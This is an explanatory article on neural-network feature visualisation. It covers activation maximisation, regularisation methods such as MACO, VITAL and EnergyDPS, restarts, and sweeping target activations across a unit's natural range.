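# Exploring neural network features with optimisation sweeps and branching runs

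## Units, activations and images made by optimisation

Feature visualisation is a method for studying what parts of a trained neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part and has a computer adjust an input, usually an image, until that part responds strongly. The finished image is a clue to what the part detects, such as stripes, fur or car wheels. Researchers have mostly used the method to find the strongest response they can get and show the image that produced it. A fuller version runs the procedure many times and compares the resulting images. The researcher can vary the target response strength from run to run (a sweep) or start several runs from the same image with different goals (branches).

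### The parts of a small classifier

A neural network might sort colour photographs, each 64 pixels square, into ten categories such as cat, dog and car. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the products and outputs a new grid. The last layer produces ten scores, one per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score.

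A neuron is the smallest piece of a layer. It computes one number from a small patch of the layer below, and that number is its activation for a given photograph. Activations change with each photograph, but the weights are fixed after training. Many networks end a layer with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so negative activations have to be read just before that step.

Image networks usually apply the same detector at every position in the picture. A channel is one detector together with all its positions. Suppose the third layer of the small classifier has 32 detectors and applies each one at 16 by 16 positions. The layer then has 8,192 neurons but only 32 channels. If channel 7 detects wheels, one of its neurons has a high activation when there is a wheel at the bottom left of the photograph, and another when the wheel is at the bottom right. Averaging over the 256 positions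 gives a single activation for the whole channel. Researchers often study channels because networks often have millions of neurons, too many to look at one by one, as Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* explains. But Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the image classifier that much of this research uses, still has more than 5,000 channels.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of neurons in one layer, meaning a sum of their activations, each multiplied by a chosen weight. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of one for itself and zero for every other neuron. Combining neurons can give intuitive results. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, the optimised image was a black-and-white mosaic. They also tried random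 directions, which often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did.

More recent work tends to learn its directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *SALVE* (2025), which presents a method for editing image classifiers, optimises images for such dictionary entries instead of for neurons. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), a paper on microscope pictures of patients' nerve cells, does the same. Here, "unit" means a neuron, a channel or a direction.

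An activation of 5 may be extreme for one unit and ordinary for another, so it has to be judged against the unit's natural range, the spread of activations that the unit shows on ordinary data. This range is simple to measure. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, through Inception V1 and plotted how often one channel took each value. Suppose that the wheel channel's average activation in the small classifier runs from about −2 to 6 across ten thousand photographs. A value of 5 is then high but normal, while 40 is far above anything those photographs produce.

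### Changing the image and leaving the network alone

During training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Feature visualisation turns this around: the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The computer starts from an image, often random noise, and feeds it through the network to get the activation of the chosen unit. It then computes the gradient, which lists how much the activation would rise or fall if each pixel were slightly brighter. The computer changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process on the new image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 such steps for most of their pictures. This method is called activation maximisation. It works for any network in which one can compute the gradient, but the peak it finds may not be the highest. It also tends to produce meaningless high-frequency noise unless the researcher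 adds a regulariser, which is a penalty or constraint on the image.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and tiny patches of natural photographs (12 by 12). Each run began with random pixels, and after each step they rescaled the image to the average overall magnitude of the training images, so that the activation could not rise merely because the pixel values grew. They repeated the optimisation from nine random starts for every unit. To their surprise, most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer, where the activation depends on the pixels in a complicated way.

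In the same paper, runs on patches of 20 by 20 pixels no longer converged on a single best pattern, so one image may not be a fair summary of a unit. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked so neatly earlier because the data were simple.

Over the following years, several papers proposed ways to suppress the noise on larger images. *Feature Visualization* collected and improved these techniques, and came with pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet and an open-source library called Lucid. The paper made the method standard for vision models. The core procedure has hardly changed since 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes it for neurons and channels in nearly the same terms as Erhan and colleagues did.

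### Looking through the dataset instead

An easier alternative to optimisation is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the highest-ranked ones. Researchers call these photographs dataset examples.

The main weakness of using photographs that strongly activate a unit is that objects in them often appear together. Molnar points out that if the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, nobody can tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) makes the same point about a bird on a branch. It adds that the collection may not contain the most informative image, and that a large set of preferred images is hard to summarise in one description. Optimisation avoids the ambiguity because it adds structure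 to the image that raises the activation. If a dog's head appears without a ball, the head is evidently enough. This is a kind of causal evidence that photographs cannot give. However, a regulariser also affects the image, and a strong one can make it hard to tell which parts came from the unit.

As *Feature Visualization* acknowledges, dataset examples have the advantage of covering every level of activation, so a researcher can look at photographs that excite the unit strongly, mildly or not at all. Optimisation normally produces one extreme positive image and sometimes an extreme negative one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues treat the two kinds of evidence as complementary. The optimised image shows what causes the unit to activate, and the photographs show how it behaves in practice and whether a second kind of picture also activates it.

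### Why one maximal image is weak evidence

The maximal image usually pushes a unit far outside its natural range. For the 45 channels in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, optimised images almost always produced activations about ten times higher than the photographs that excited each channel most. In the small classifier, that would mean a wheel channel reaching 60 when no photograph gets it past 6. Such an image shows the unit in a state that it never enters in the network's ordinary use, though any wheels in the image are still a reasonable hint about what the unit responds to.

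Stopping the optimisation early does not fix this. Borowski and colleagues stopped each run once the activation matched that of the top photographs. The resulting images looked no more like photographs, had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. This is evidence against stopping early, but because those images were unfinished, it leaves open whether a better-designed method would work, one that keeps refining the image while holding the activation at a moderate level.

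The maximal image also doesn't show what activates a unit moderately, which matters because units are moderately active most of the time. For some units, it is still a decent guide. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found that photographs that strongly activated curve detectors in Inception V1 contained curves at the expected angle, while those that activated them moderately contained rougher curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle.

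Other units respond to several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a study of language models, reports that each concept tends to occupy its own part of such a neuron's activation range, with limited overlap. The study gives example texts from the low, middle and high parts of the range for two neurons, one associated mainly with science and technology and the other with business, and the subject matter shifts across the range. But in at least one neuron in GPT-2, an early language model, the concepts overlapped completely. The evidence for image networks is more tentative. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the meanings of a mixed unit, notes that collecting more than the top activations covers a wider span of strengths and may bring in more concepts.

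Negative activations can be informative too. Molnar's chapter shows channel 484 in the mixed4d layer of Inception V1, before ReLU. Pushing its activation up produces wheels, and pushing it down produces something that seems to have eyes, which would be hard to guess from the wheels. Something similar happens in the brain. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, searches for the images that suppress a neuron most as well as those that excite it most, because for many neurons the exciting images alone would capture only half of what shapes the response.

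Quite different images may produce the same response from a unit. In *Feature Visualization*, optimising an image for one neuron produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, so the neuron more likely responds to the texture of fur. The dataset examples supported this reading, and included a spoon similar in colour and texture to a dog's coat. Repeating the run from new random noise is a poor way to find such alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge on similar images, even for units with several distinct preferences, such as one that responds to both human and lion faces. Agreement between repeats is therefore evidence that the procedure is stable, but not that the unit has only one preferred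 kind of input.

An image that strongly excites its chosen unit may excite other units in the layer even more. Erhan and colleagues tested each optimised pattern on every unit in a layer and found that most patterns were specific to their own unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that in a larger classifier, an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well, because the two antelopes look alike.

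### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of Inception V1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue that no subtle common property explains this, because the optimised images show whiskers and eyes in one place and shiny bonnets in another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They count a neuron as polysemantic only if it is highly active for two distinct concepts and interfering with it changes the network's behaviour on both.

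According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as fur or a curve) than it has neurons, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes features to interfere with each other, but only rarely if few are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions. When each feature appeared only rarely in the data, the networks stored more than two features.

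Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they can also arise when a network has room for all its features but the features' directions do not line up with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Researchers also dispute whether many units that look polysemantic really are. A single maximal image can seldom settle the question, because it may show only one of the unit's preferences.

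### Sweeps and branches

A sweep covers the missing strengths with a series of runs in which one setting varies and the rest stay fixed. That setting is usually the target, which is what the researcher asks a run to achieve. For the wheel channel, a researcher might request activations of −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, which span the natural range, and then 12 and 40 to see what happens beyond it. If the image for 2 shows dinner plates and wheels appear only at 6, the channel is more of a circle detector than its maximal image suggests.

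Branches are runs that start from the same input, called the seed, or from the same saved point of an earlier run, but have different targets. The seed can be noise or a photograph. Branches help to find different inputs that excite the same unit, because their targets can share one requirement and differ in another. In an early example from Nguyen and colleagues, optimising for "bird" and "apron" together, and then for "bird" and "candles", gives two quite different pictures of birds that both excite the bird unit. In the small classifier, a researcher could start every branch from the same photograph of a street and set a target of 6 for the wheel activation, adding fur in one branch, stripes in another and nothing in a third. Since the starting image is the same, differences between the results must come from the targets or from chance. To find out how much chance contributes, the researcher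 repeats a run with the same target and fresh randomness, which is called a restart.

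## Producing a visualisation that repeats

A sweep compares images from separate runs, so it is only reliable if each run gives a similar image when repeated. If the wheel channel gives dinner plates at a target of 2 and wheels at 6, but two runs at 6 can differ just as much, the researcher can't attribute the difference to the target. Whether runs repeat depends on what the researcher maximises, how the computer represents the image, which constraints apply and when the run stops. Most published work on these choices covers runs that maximise activation, but much of it also applies to runs with a moderate target.

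### The objective and the update rule

Every run maximises a single number, the objective. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write its general form as the activation minus a weighted penalty:

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The weight of the penalty is λ, and x* is the image with the highest score, a(x) − λR(x). Suppose a noisy image gives the wheel channel an activation of 60 and has a penalty of 500, while a smoother one gives 40 and has a penalty of 100. With λ at 0.01 the noisy image scores higher, 55 to 39, but with λ at 0.1 the smoother one does, 30 to 10. The same unit can therefore produce quite different images under different values of λ, so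 λ has to stay fixed throughout a sweep.

The computer climbs towards that image in small steps, each of which follows this rule:

x ← x + η · ∂[ a(x) − λR(x) ] / ∂x

The last factor is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the gradient at one pixel is 0.4 and η is 0.05, that pixel becomes brighter by 0.02. Most researchers use a refinement such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each number separately. The climb usually ends near one of many local peaks, and small differences at the start or along the way can decide which one.

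### Choosing what to maximise

Maximising a single neuron gives the most specific picture. The neuron's activation depends only on its own patch of the image, so the pattern appears in a known place and pixels outside the patch receive no gradient. This helps when studying position or size. A channel objective averages the activation over all positions and tends to fill the picture with copies of the pattern, which makes the pattern easier to recognise. *Feature Visualization* used channel objectives for most of its images.

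An image with one strong wheel and an image with twenty faint ones may have the same average activation. As a compromise, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, add 0.3 times the highest activation at any position to 0.7 times the average of the positive activations. They report that this was more stable than using the highest activation alone and helped to suppress repetitive textures.

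The objective for a direction is the weighted sum of activations that defines it. There is some evidence that directions from a learned dictionary give clearer pictures than neurons. Zhou and colleagues used the same method to generate images for 100 random neurons and 100 random dictionary entries, then had the language model GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. The neurons averaged 2.24 out of 4 and the dictionary entries 2.90.

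However, retraining a dictionary may not produce the same directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders of the same size that differed only in their random seeds. With 512 entries, 91.8% of the directions in one dictionary had a match in the other, but with 32,768 entries only 54.5% did. A researcher who retrains a large dictionary may therefore find no match for the direction used in an earlier sweep, even if the image optimisation was stable. It is safer to save the dictionary along with the images.

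For the categories at a classifier's output, one can maximise either the raw score (called the logit) or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. The probability of category i is

exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where z stands for the scores. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* points out, a high probability does not require a high score, because the other scores may simply be low. Take the small classifier with ten categories. If "car" scores 2 and everything else scores 0, the probability of "car" is about 45%. Lowering the other nine scores to −5 raises it to 99%, though the image contains no more evidence of a car than before. *Feature Visualization* found that raw scores gave better pictures. It also suggests another possible reason, which is that probabilities are just harder to optimise.

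### Why raw pixels give noise

*Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise in unregularised runs to layers that skip positions or pool small blocks of numbers into one. Backpropagation through these layers gives some pixels larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and every optimisation step adds more of that pattern to the image. Networks are also sensitive to fine detail that people barely notice, which is why tiny alterations to an image can make a network misclassify it, producing what is called an adversarial example. The noise is still not fully explained.

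The direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or to blur the image after each step. Both methods also weaken real edges, which is a serious problem when the unit detects edges.

Fourier parameterisation leaves edges possible. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to ripples one or two pixels wide, and the Fourier transform lists the strength of each wave (its magnitude) and where its crests fall (its phase). The computer optimises this list, z, and converts it back into pixels each time it needs an image:

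x = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w is a set of fixed weights that boost the broad waves. Broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs, and the weights give them a similar advantage in the optimisation, so large shapes form before ripples. Colours need a similar correction, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. *Feature Visualization* measured that correlation on the training images and optimised in colour axes that remove it.

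This changes how fast the run moves in each direction, and so which peak it is likely to reach. It is not strictly a penalty, because every image is still reachable and fine ripples can still form if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not settle whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

Random transformations are another way to reduce the noise. Before each step, the computer shifts, scales or rotates the image slightly, so the run in effect maximises the average activation over many versions of the image. Noise that depends on the exact alignment of pixels no longer activates the unit after a shift of three pixels, but a shape such as a wheel still does. *Feature Visualization* padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to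 8 and cropped the padding. Rotating the image also makes a unit tuned to one exact angle look more tolerant than it is.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

By 2023 this recipe was failing on newer, deeper networks, where boosting the broad waves was no longer enough. Fel and colleagues used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. On average, these images had far more energy in the fine ripples than photographs do.

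Their method, MACO (for magnitude constrained optimisation), takes the choice away from the optimiser. It sets the magnitude r of every wave to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases φ:

φ* = argmax over φ of E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)))) ]

Here τ is a random transformation and E is the average over such transformations. The rationale comes from experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO has no λ to tune and half as many numbers to optimise. The only transformations it needs are random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average, and a little added noise.

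Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier recipe and with pixel optimisation, using 500 images of output categories. In one test, they checked whether six other classifiers recognised the intended category. For images made from a ResNetV2 network, the classifier VGG16 recognised the category in 90% of the MACO images and 20% of the Fourier ones. The images were still far from realistic. On that network, MACO scored 313 and the Fourier recipe 318 on FID, a measure of the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

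In one study, 174 people predicted which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a unit more. Participants who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen Fourier images, and the Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no visualisation.

When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's crops and then its noise, the category score more than doubled, from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less natural, with FID worsening from 208 to 325. Activation alone is therefore a poor way to choose between runs. Constraining images to the natural spectrum also has a drawback, since a unit may respond to something with an unusual mix of waves. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from that spectrum.

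### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

MACO makes the image natural in one statistical respect. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further by optimising an image so that its activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of reference photographs, rather than maximising the activation. The references are either random members of a category or the image patches that most excite an inner unit.

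For a channel with 256 positions in an earlier layer of the small classifier, for example, the computer sorts the 256 activations for the generated image and does the same for the reference. It then pulls the generated image's highest value towards the reference's highest, the second highest towards the second highest, and so on. The loss is the average squared difference between the paired values, added up over the chosen layers, plus small penalties on pixel differences and overall brightness values. Position doesn't affect the matching, so the image need not copy the layout of any photograph. But the method does discourage the repetitive patterns typical of older visualisations. If a photograph of a car has high wheel activations at ten positions, an image tiled with wheels that has them at two hundred will score badly.

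Matching everything would add grass to the visualisation of an ear detector, because photographs that excite the detector often have grass in the background. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the unit under study. In their example, the background channel is highly active but has almost no relevance for the ear unit, so the weighting keeps the background out of the picture.

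They tested VITAL on five networks against the Fourier recipe, MACO and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also draws on feature statistics. CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with captions, then tried to name the category in each image:

| Images made from ResNet50 | Category named correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 29.9% |
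| MACO | 12.9% |
| Fourier recipe | 6.7% |

The gap was even wider on a large vision transformer, where VITAL scored 68.2% and MACO scored 3.9%. DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL on ResNet50, at 36 against 59. In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL much higher for both categories and inner units. They also described VITAL's category images in words closer to the true label when given no hint.

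These large differences show that people can read the images, but they are weaker evidence about the network. The references have already excited the unit, so the image can include whatever those photographs have in common, such as the tennis ball that always appears with the dog. Relevance weighting reduces this problem but does not remove it. VITAL's loss also has no target activation for the researcher to set. To sweep a unit with VITAL, the researcher would have to change the references, for example by taking photographs from successive parts of the unit's natural activation range.

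### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of climbing

Zhou and colleagues object to the idea of a single best image. With as many dimensions as an image has, they argue, the highest peak can be quite unlike the typical images that excite a unit. They ask for a whole distribution of images, q, with two properties. Its average activation must reach a chosen level m, and it must otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over q of log(q/p), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The solution has a simple form:

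q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where s(x) is the unit's activation, β depends on the level m and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at zero, q is just the distribution of natural images. With β at 0.5, an image with an activation of 6 becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to one with an activation of 2. An unnatural image stays improbable unless its activation is extreme.

Zhou and colleagues call this a soft constraint because only the average has to reach m. A hard constraint would discard every image below a threshold, as a researcher does when looking only at the top few photographs. They compared the two in a two-dimensional toy problem, with an average activation of 7 for both. The soft version stayed closer to the original distribution, at a distance of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.62 for the hard version. Raising the target by 0.08 moved the soft version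 by 0.019 and the hard version by 0.035. This smaller shift matters for sweeps, where neighbouring targets should give similar results unless the unit's behaviour changes.

To sample from q, they need a stand-in for p, and they use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing noise in many small steps. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds a nudge to each step:

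1. The diffusion model estimates the clean image hidden in the current noisy one.
2. The computer takes the ordinary denoising step.
3. It feeds the estimated clean image through the network under study and computes how to change the noisy image so that the unit's activation rises.
4. It adds a small change in that direction and moves on to the next step.

The nudge approximates the correction that the formula for q requires at each noise level, because the correction itself is impractical to compute. The advantage of the nudge is that it doesn't require training anything new for each unit.

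The main test used 100 dictionary entries from one layer of DINOv3, a vision model. The baselines were MACO and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate the entry. Zhou and colleagues tuned all three methods to similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. EnergyDPS scored highest on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, with 0.58 against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second measure, NRQM, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored nearly the same (6.78 and 6.75), and MACO scored 4.49.

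Four people and two AI models also rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made it. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but the margins varied widely. One person's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, and another's were 3.57 and 1.02. The comparison with MACO deserves some caution, because Zhou and colleagues describe their version as optimising pixels under simple transformations and do not mention the fixed magnitudes that define MACO.

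A larger concern is how much of the image comes from the diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that the images should be understood relative to the chosen diffusion model, and that a model of natural images may miss unnatural patterns that influence the network.

For most sweeps, MACO or the Fourier recipe with transformations is a sensible default, since the picture then depends relatively little on anything but the network. EnergyDPS and VITAL are useful as a second view, especially when the default images are unreadable. Agreement between methods with such different biases is better evidence than agreement between repeats of one method. The extra time is modest. On one Nvidia H100 processor, EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image and Zhou and colleagues' MACO took 48, so a sweep of seven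 targets with five restarts each would take 56 minutes with EnergyDPS and 28 with MACO.

### How many steps to take

Published step counts vary by a factor of ten. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps for MACO, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* used 1,000 for every image. One cannot rely on running the optimisation until it converges, because *Feature Visualization* found that results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that its runs never fully converged.

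Running the optimisation for longer can also spoil the image. Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, studied a small network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell in images 78 pixels square. They optimised images for four channels using Adam, random transformations and Fourier parameterisation, and saved them at intervals. Some channels developed faster than others, and structure seemed to form from the edges inwards. After too many steps the images looked "blown out", like an overexposed photograph, and lost their subtler details. Units in deeper layers generally needed more steps to reach a similar stage.

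To choose a step count, the researcher can save the image at 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 steps for a few units in the layer. The right count is one at which the content has stopped changing but the contrast has not yet obscured the detail. The researcher should then use that count for the whole sweep. If each run stops when its image looks good, the images will differ in how far they have been optimised as well as in their targets.

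A newer method needs far fewer steps, at least when the run starts from a photograph. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace the gradient with what they call a pullback. For any one image, a network behaves roughly like a single large table of weights, W(x), that multiplies the pixels. The gradient also takes account of how that table would change if the image changed, and the pullback leaves this part out. For ReLU, where the two would otherwise coincide, they soften the on-off switch during the backward calculation only. Typically they take five steps, each of the form

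x ← x + α · v/‖v‖

where v is the pullback and α a fixed step size. After ten steps towards "ostrich", photographs without any ostriches showed recognisable necks, eyes and beaks, while the ordinary gradient gave mostly noise.

Across three networks, following pullbacks scored better than following gradients on all five main measures of explanation quality. The measures cover how well the change to a photograph explains a category score, so they don't show how well the method would work for inner units or for runs that start from noise.

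### What restarts show

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, give an unusually clear account of how runs vary. TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts the activity an fMRI scanner would record at about 20,000 points on a person's brain surface. It reads the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent treated seven brain regions as units and made five restarts for each, 35 images in all. They used 3,000 steps per image, a Fourier parameterisation in shades of grey and the same settings for every region. Their computer minimised the following loss:

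L = −(mean activation in the region) + β · (mean activation elsewhere) + λ‖S‖²

S is the list of Fourier values, β was 1, and λ was 0.001. The middle term was added because images made without it tended to excite many regions at once.

The images showed the same kind of content across restarts, but the details varied. All five still images for a region that responds to motion (MT) showed sharp radial or diagonal streaks. The five for a region that prefers faces (FFA) all had face-like parts, such as eyes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw, in different arrangements. The images for a region that prefers places (PPA) were the most uniform, but they showed parallel straight lines that Bladon and Bent were unwilling to call scenes or buildings, so close agreement between restarts does not make an image meaningful.

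Bladon and Bent also report that runs with identical random seed numbers drifted apart. The seed number fixes only the random draws, such as the starting noise. To save time and memory, the computer stored numbers in a 16-bit format, which keeps about three significant digits. Graphics processors also do not always add numbers in the same order. In this format 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Over 3,000 steps, such tiny differences can lead a run to a different peak. Their runs still produced something face-like each time, but not the same face. Using 32-bit numbers and forcing a fixed order of operations makes exact repetition more likely, though the run takes longer.

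The cleanest face that Bladon and Bent's procedure produced did not have the highest activation in its group. This is one hand-picked case, and they put that face in the published grid in place of one of the five ordinary restarts, so the face column looks somewhat better than the method's usual output. But a comparison of two settings also suggests that the image with the highest activation is not always the clearest. A colour version of the face image reached an activation of 0.343, only slightly above the grey version's 0.339, but had a pink and teal texture spread over the face. Both scored far higher than the one face photograph they tried, which reached 0.080.

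Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image from the restarts by eye rather than by activation. That is reasonable for an illustration but risky as evidence, because someone who expects a face will pick the most face-like image. It is better to show all the restarts, or to set a selection rule before looking at the images. Five restarts also give only a rough estimate of the spread, and Bladon and Bent did not attempt significance tests.

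### A checklist for accepting a run

Before a run goes into a sweep, a researcher can check the following:

1. **Settings.** The record includes the unit, objective, penalties, transformations, step count, random seed number and number format. For a learned direction, it also includes the dictionary.
2. **Activation.** The final image, without random transformations, gives an activation clearly different from that of random noise. The researcher has noted where it falls in the unit's natural range.
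3. **Robustness.** The activation holds up when the image shifts by a few pixels.
4. **Steps.** The content is the same at half the step count, and the image is not blown out.
5. **Restarts.** At least five restarts show the same kind of thing, and the researcher has kept them all.
6. **Specificity.** The image does not excite a related unit more than its own. In Bladon and Bent's study, the image for visual area V3 failed this test, with a predicted activation of 0.18 in V3 and 0.25 in the neighbouring V4.
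7. **Outside influence.** If the method used a diffusion model or reference photographs, the main content also appears with a different model, different photographs or neither.

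## Sweeping the target over a range

A run that maximises activation has no level at which it should stop. A sweep needs runs that aim for an exact amount, such as an activation of 2 from the wheel channel, and keep improving the image once they get there. One way to do this is to penalise the squared distance between the activation and a target t:

L(x) = (a(x) − t)² + λR(x)

The computer now minimises L, and each run in the sweep has a different t. The gradient of the first term is 2(a(x) − t) times the gradient of the activation. If t is 6 and the activation is 2, the factor is −8, so a downhill step on L raises the activation. If the activation overshoots to 8, the factor is +4 and the next step lowers it. At 6 the factor is zero and only the penalty still changes the image, so the run can keep removing noise while the first term holds the activation near its target. The early-stopped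 runs of Borowski and colleagues did not include this period of noise removal near the target.

Many different images can produce the same target activation, and together they form a level set. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) maps level sets for neurons in the visual cortex, using their responses to a grid of computer-generated images. It traces 21 evenly spaced levels between the lowest and highest response. One level set is a closed loop, along which the image keeps changing while the response stays the same. A targeted run returns only one image from a level set, and the penalty and starting image determine which one. More images usually produce moderate activations than activations near a unit's maximum, so moderate targets need at least as many restarts as extreme ones.

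With random transformations, the run minimises the average of (a − t)² over all the shifts, which equals the squared error of the average activation plus the activation's variance. Suppose t is 6 and an image's activation is 2 for half the shifts and 10 for the other half. Its average activation is 6, but its loss is 16. An image with a steady activation of 5 has a loss of only 1, so the run will settle on the second image and miss the target.

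### The linear case

For a linear unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, one can work out the whole sweep by hand. Let a(x) = w·x, and let the penalty be the squared distance from a seed s:

L(x) = (w·x − t)² + λ|x − s|²

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

(w·x − t)w + λ(x − s) = 0

The first term is a multiple of w, so x − s must be a multiple of w too. Putting x = s + cw into the equation and solving for c gives

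x = s + w(t − w·s)/(λ + |w|²)

The attained activation is therefore

w·x = w·s + (t − w·s) · |w|²/(λ + |w|²)

Take |w|² = 4, λ = 1 and a seed with an activation of 1. Each run then covers four fifths of the distance from the seed's activation to the target:

| Requested activation | Final image | Attained activation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | s − w | −3 |
| 1 | s | 1 |
| 6 | s + w | 5 |
| 11 | s + 2w | 9 |

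The runs fall short because the penalty pulls them back towards the seed, and the shortfall grows with the distance to the target. The shortfall also depends on the unit. If |w|² were 1 instead of 4, the same settings would cover only half the distance, and a run with a target of 6 would reach 3.5. Two units compared at a target of 6 could actually have reached 5 and 3.5.

For this reason, the researcher should plot attained against requested activation before looking at the images. Each run, including each restart, is one dot, and a diagonal line shows where the two activations are equal. Shading the natural range also helps. In the example, the dots lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.8, and the researcher can reduce the shortfall by either lowering λ or requesting a higher activation (requesting 7.25 attains 6). In a real network the slope varies along the sweep, so there is no formula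 for the correction. Labelling each image with its attained activation avoids most of the confusion.

In the middle column of the table, every image is the seed plus some amount of the same pattern, which is reversed for targets below the seed's level. If the images in a real sweep change from dinner plates to wheels partway through, this simple model cannot explain it. The change must come from a nonlinearity in the network, a different kind of penalty or chance.

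### Choosing the targets

The natural range gives the scale, but its minimum and maximum are unreliable because each depends on a single photograph. The 1st and 99th percentiles are steadier. Suppose the wheel channel's 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles are −1.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 4.4. Using these five values as targets would put three of them between −0.3 and 0.9, where half of all photographs fall, and leave none between 0.9 and 4.4, where the plates may turn into wheels. Spacing the targets evenly covers that gap. Each target should be labelled with its percentile as well as its value, because the upper levels are rare.

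Measuring targets in multiples of each unit's natural spread makes units easier to compare. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) did this for recording sites in monkeys' brains, whose firing rates differ widely. The study's photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second at one site and between 27 and 164 at another. The common scale made it possible to average results over both sites.

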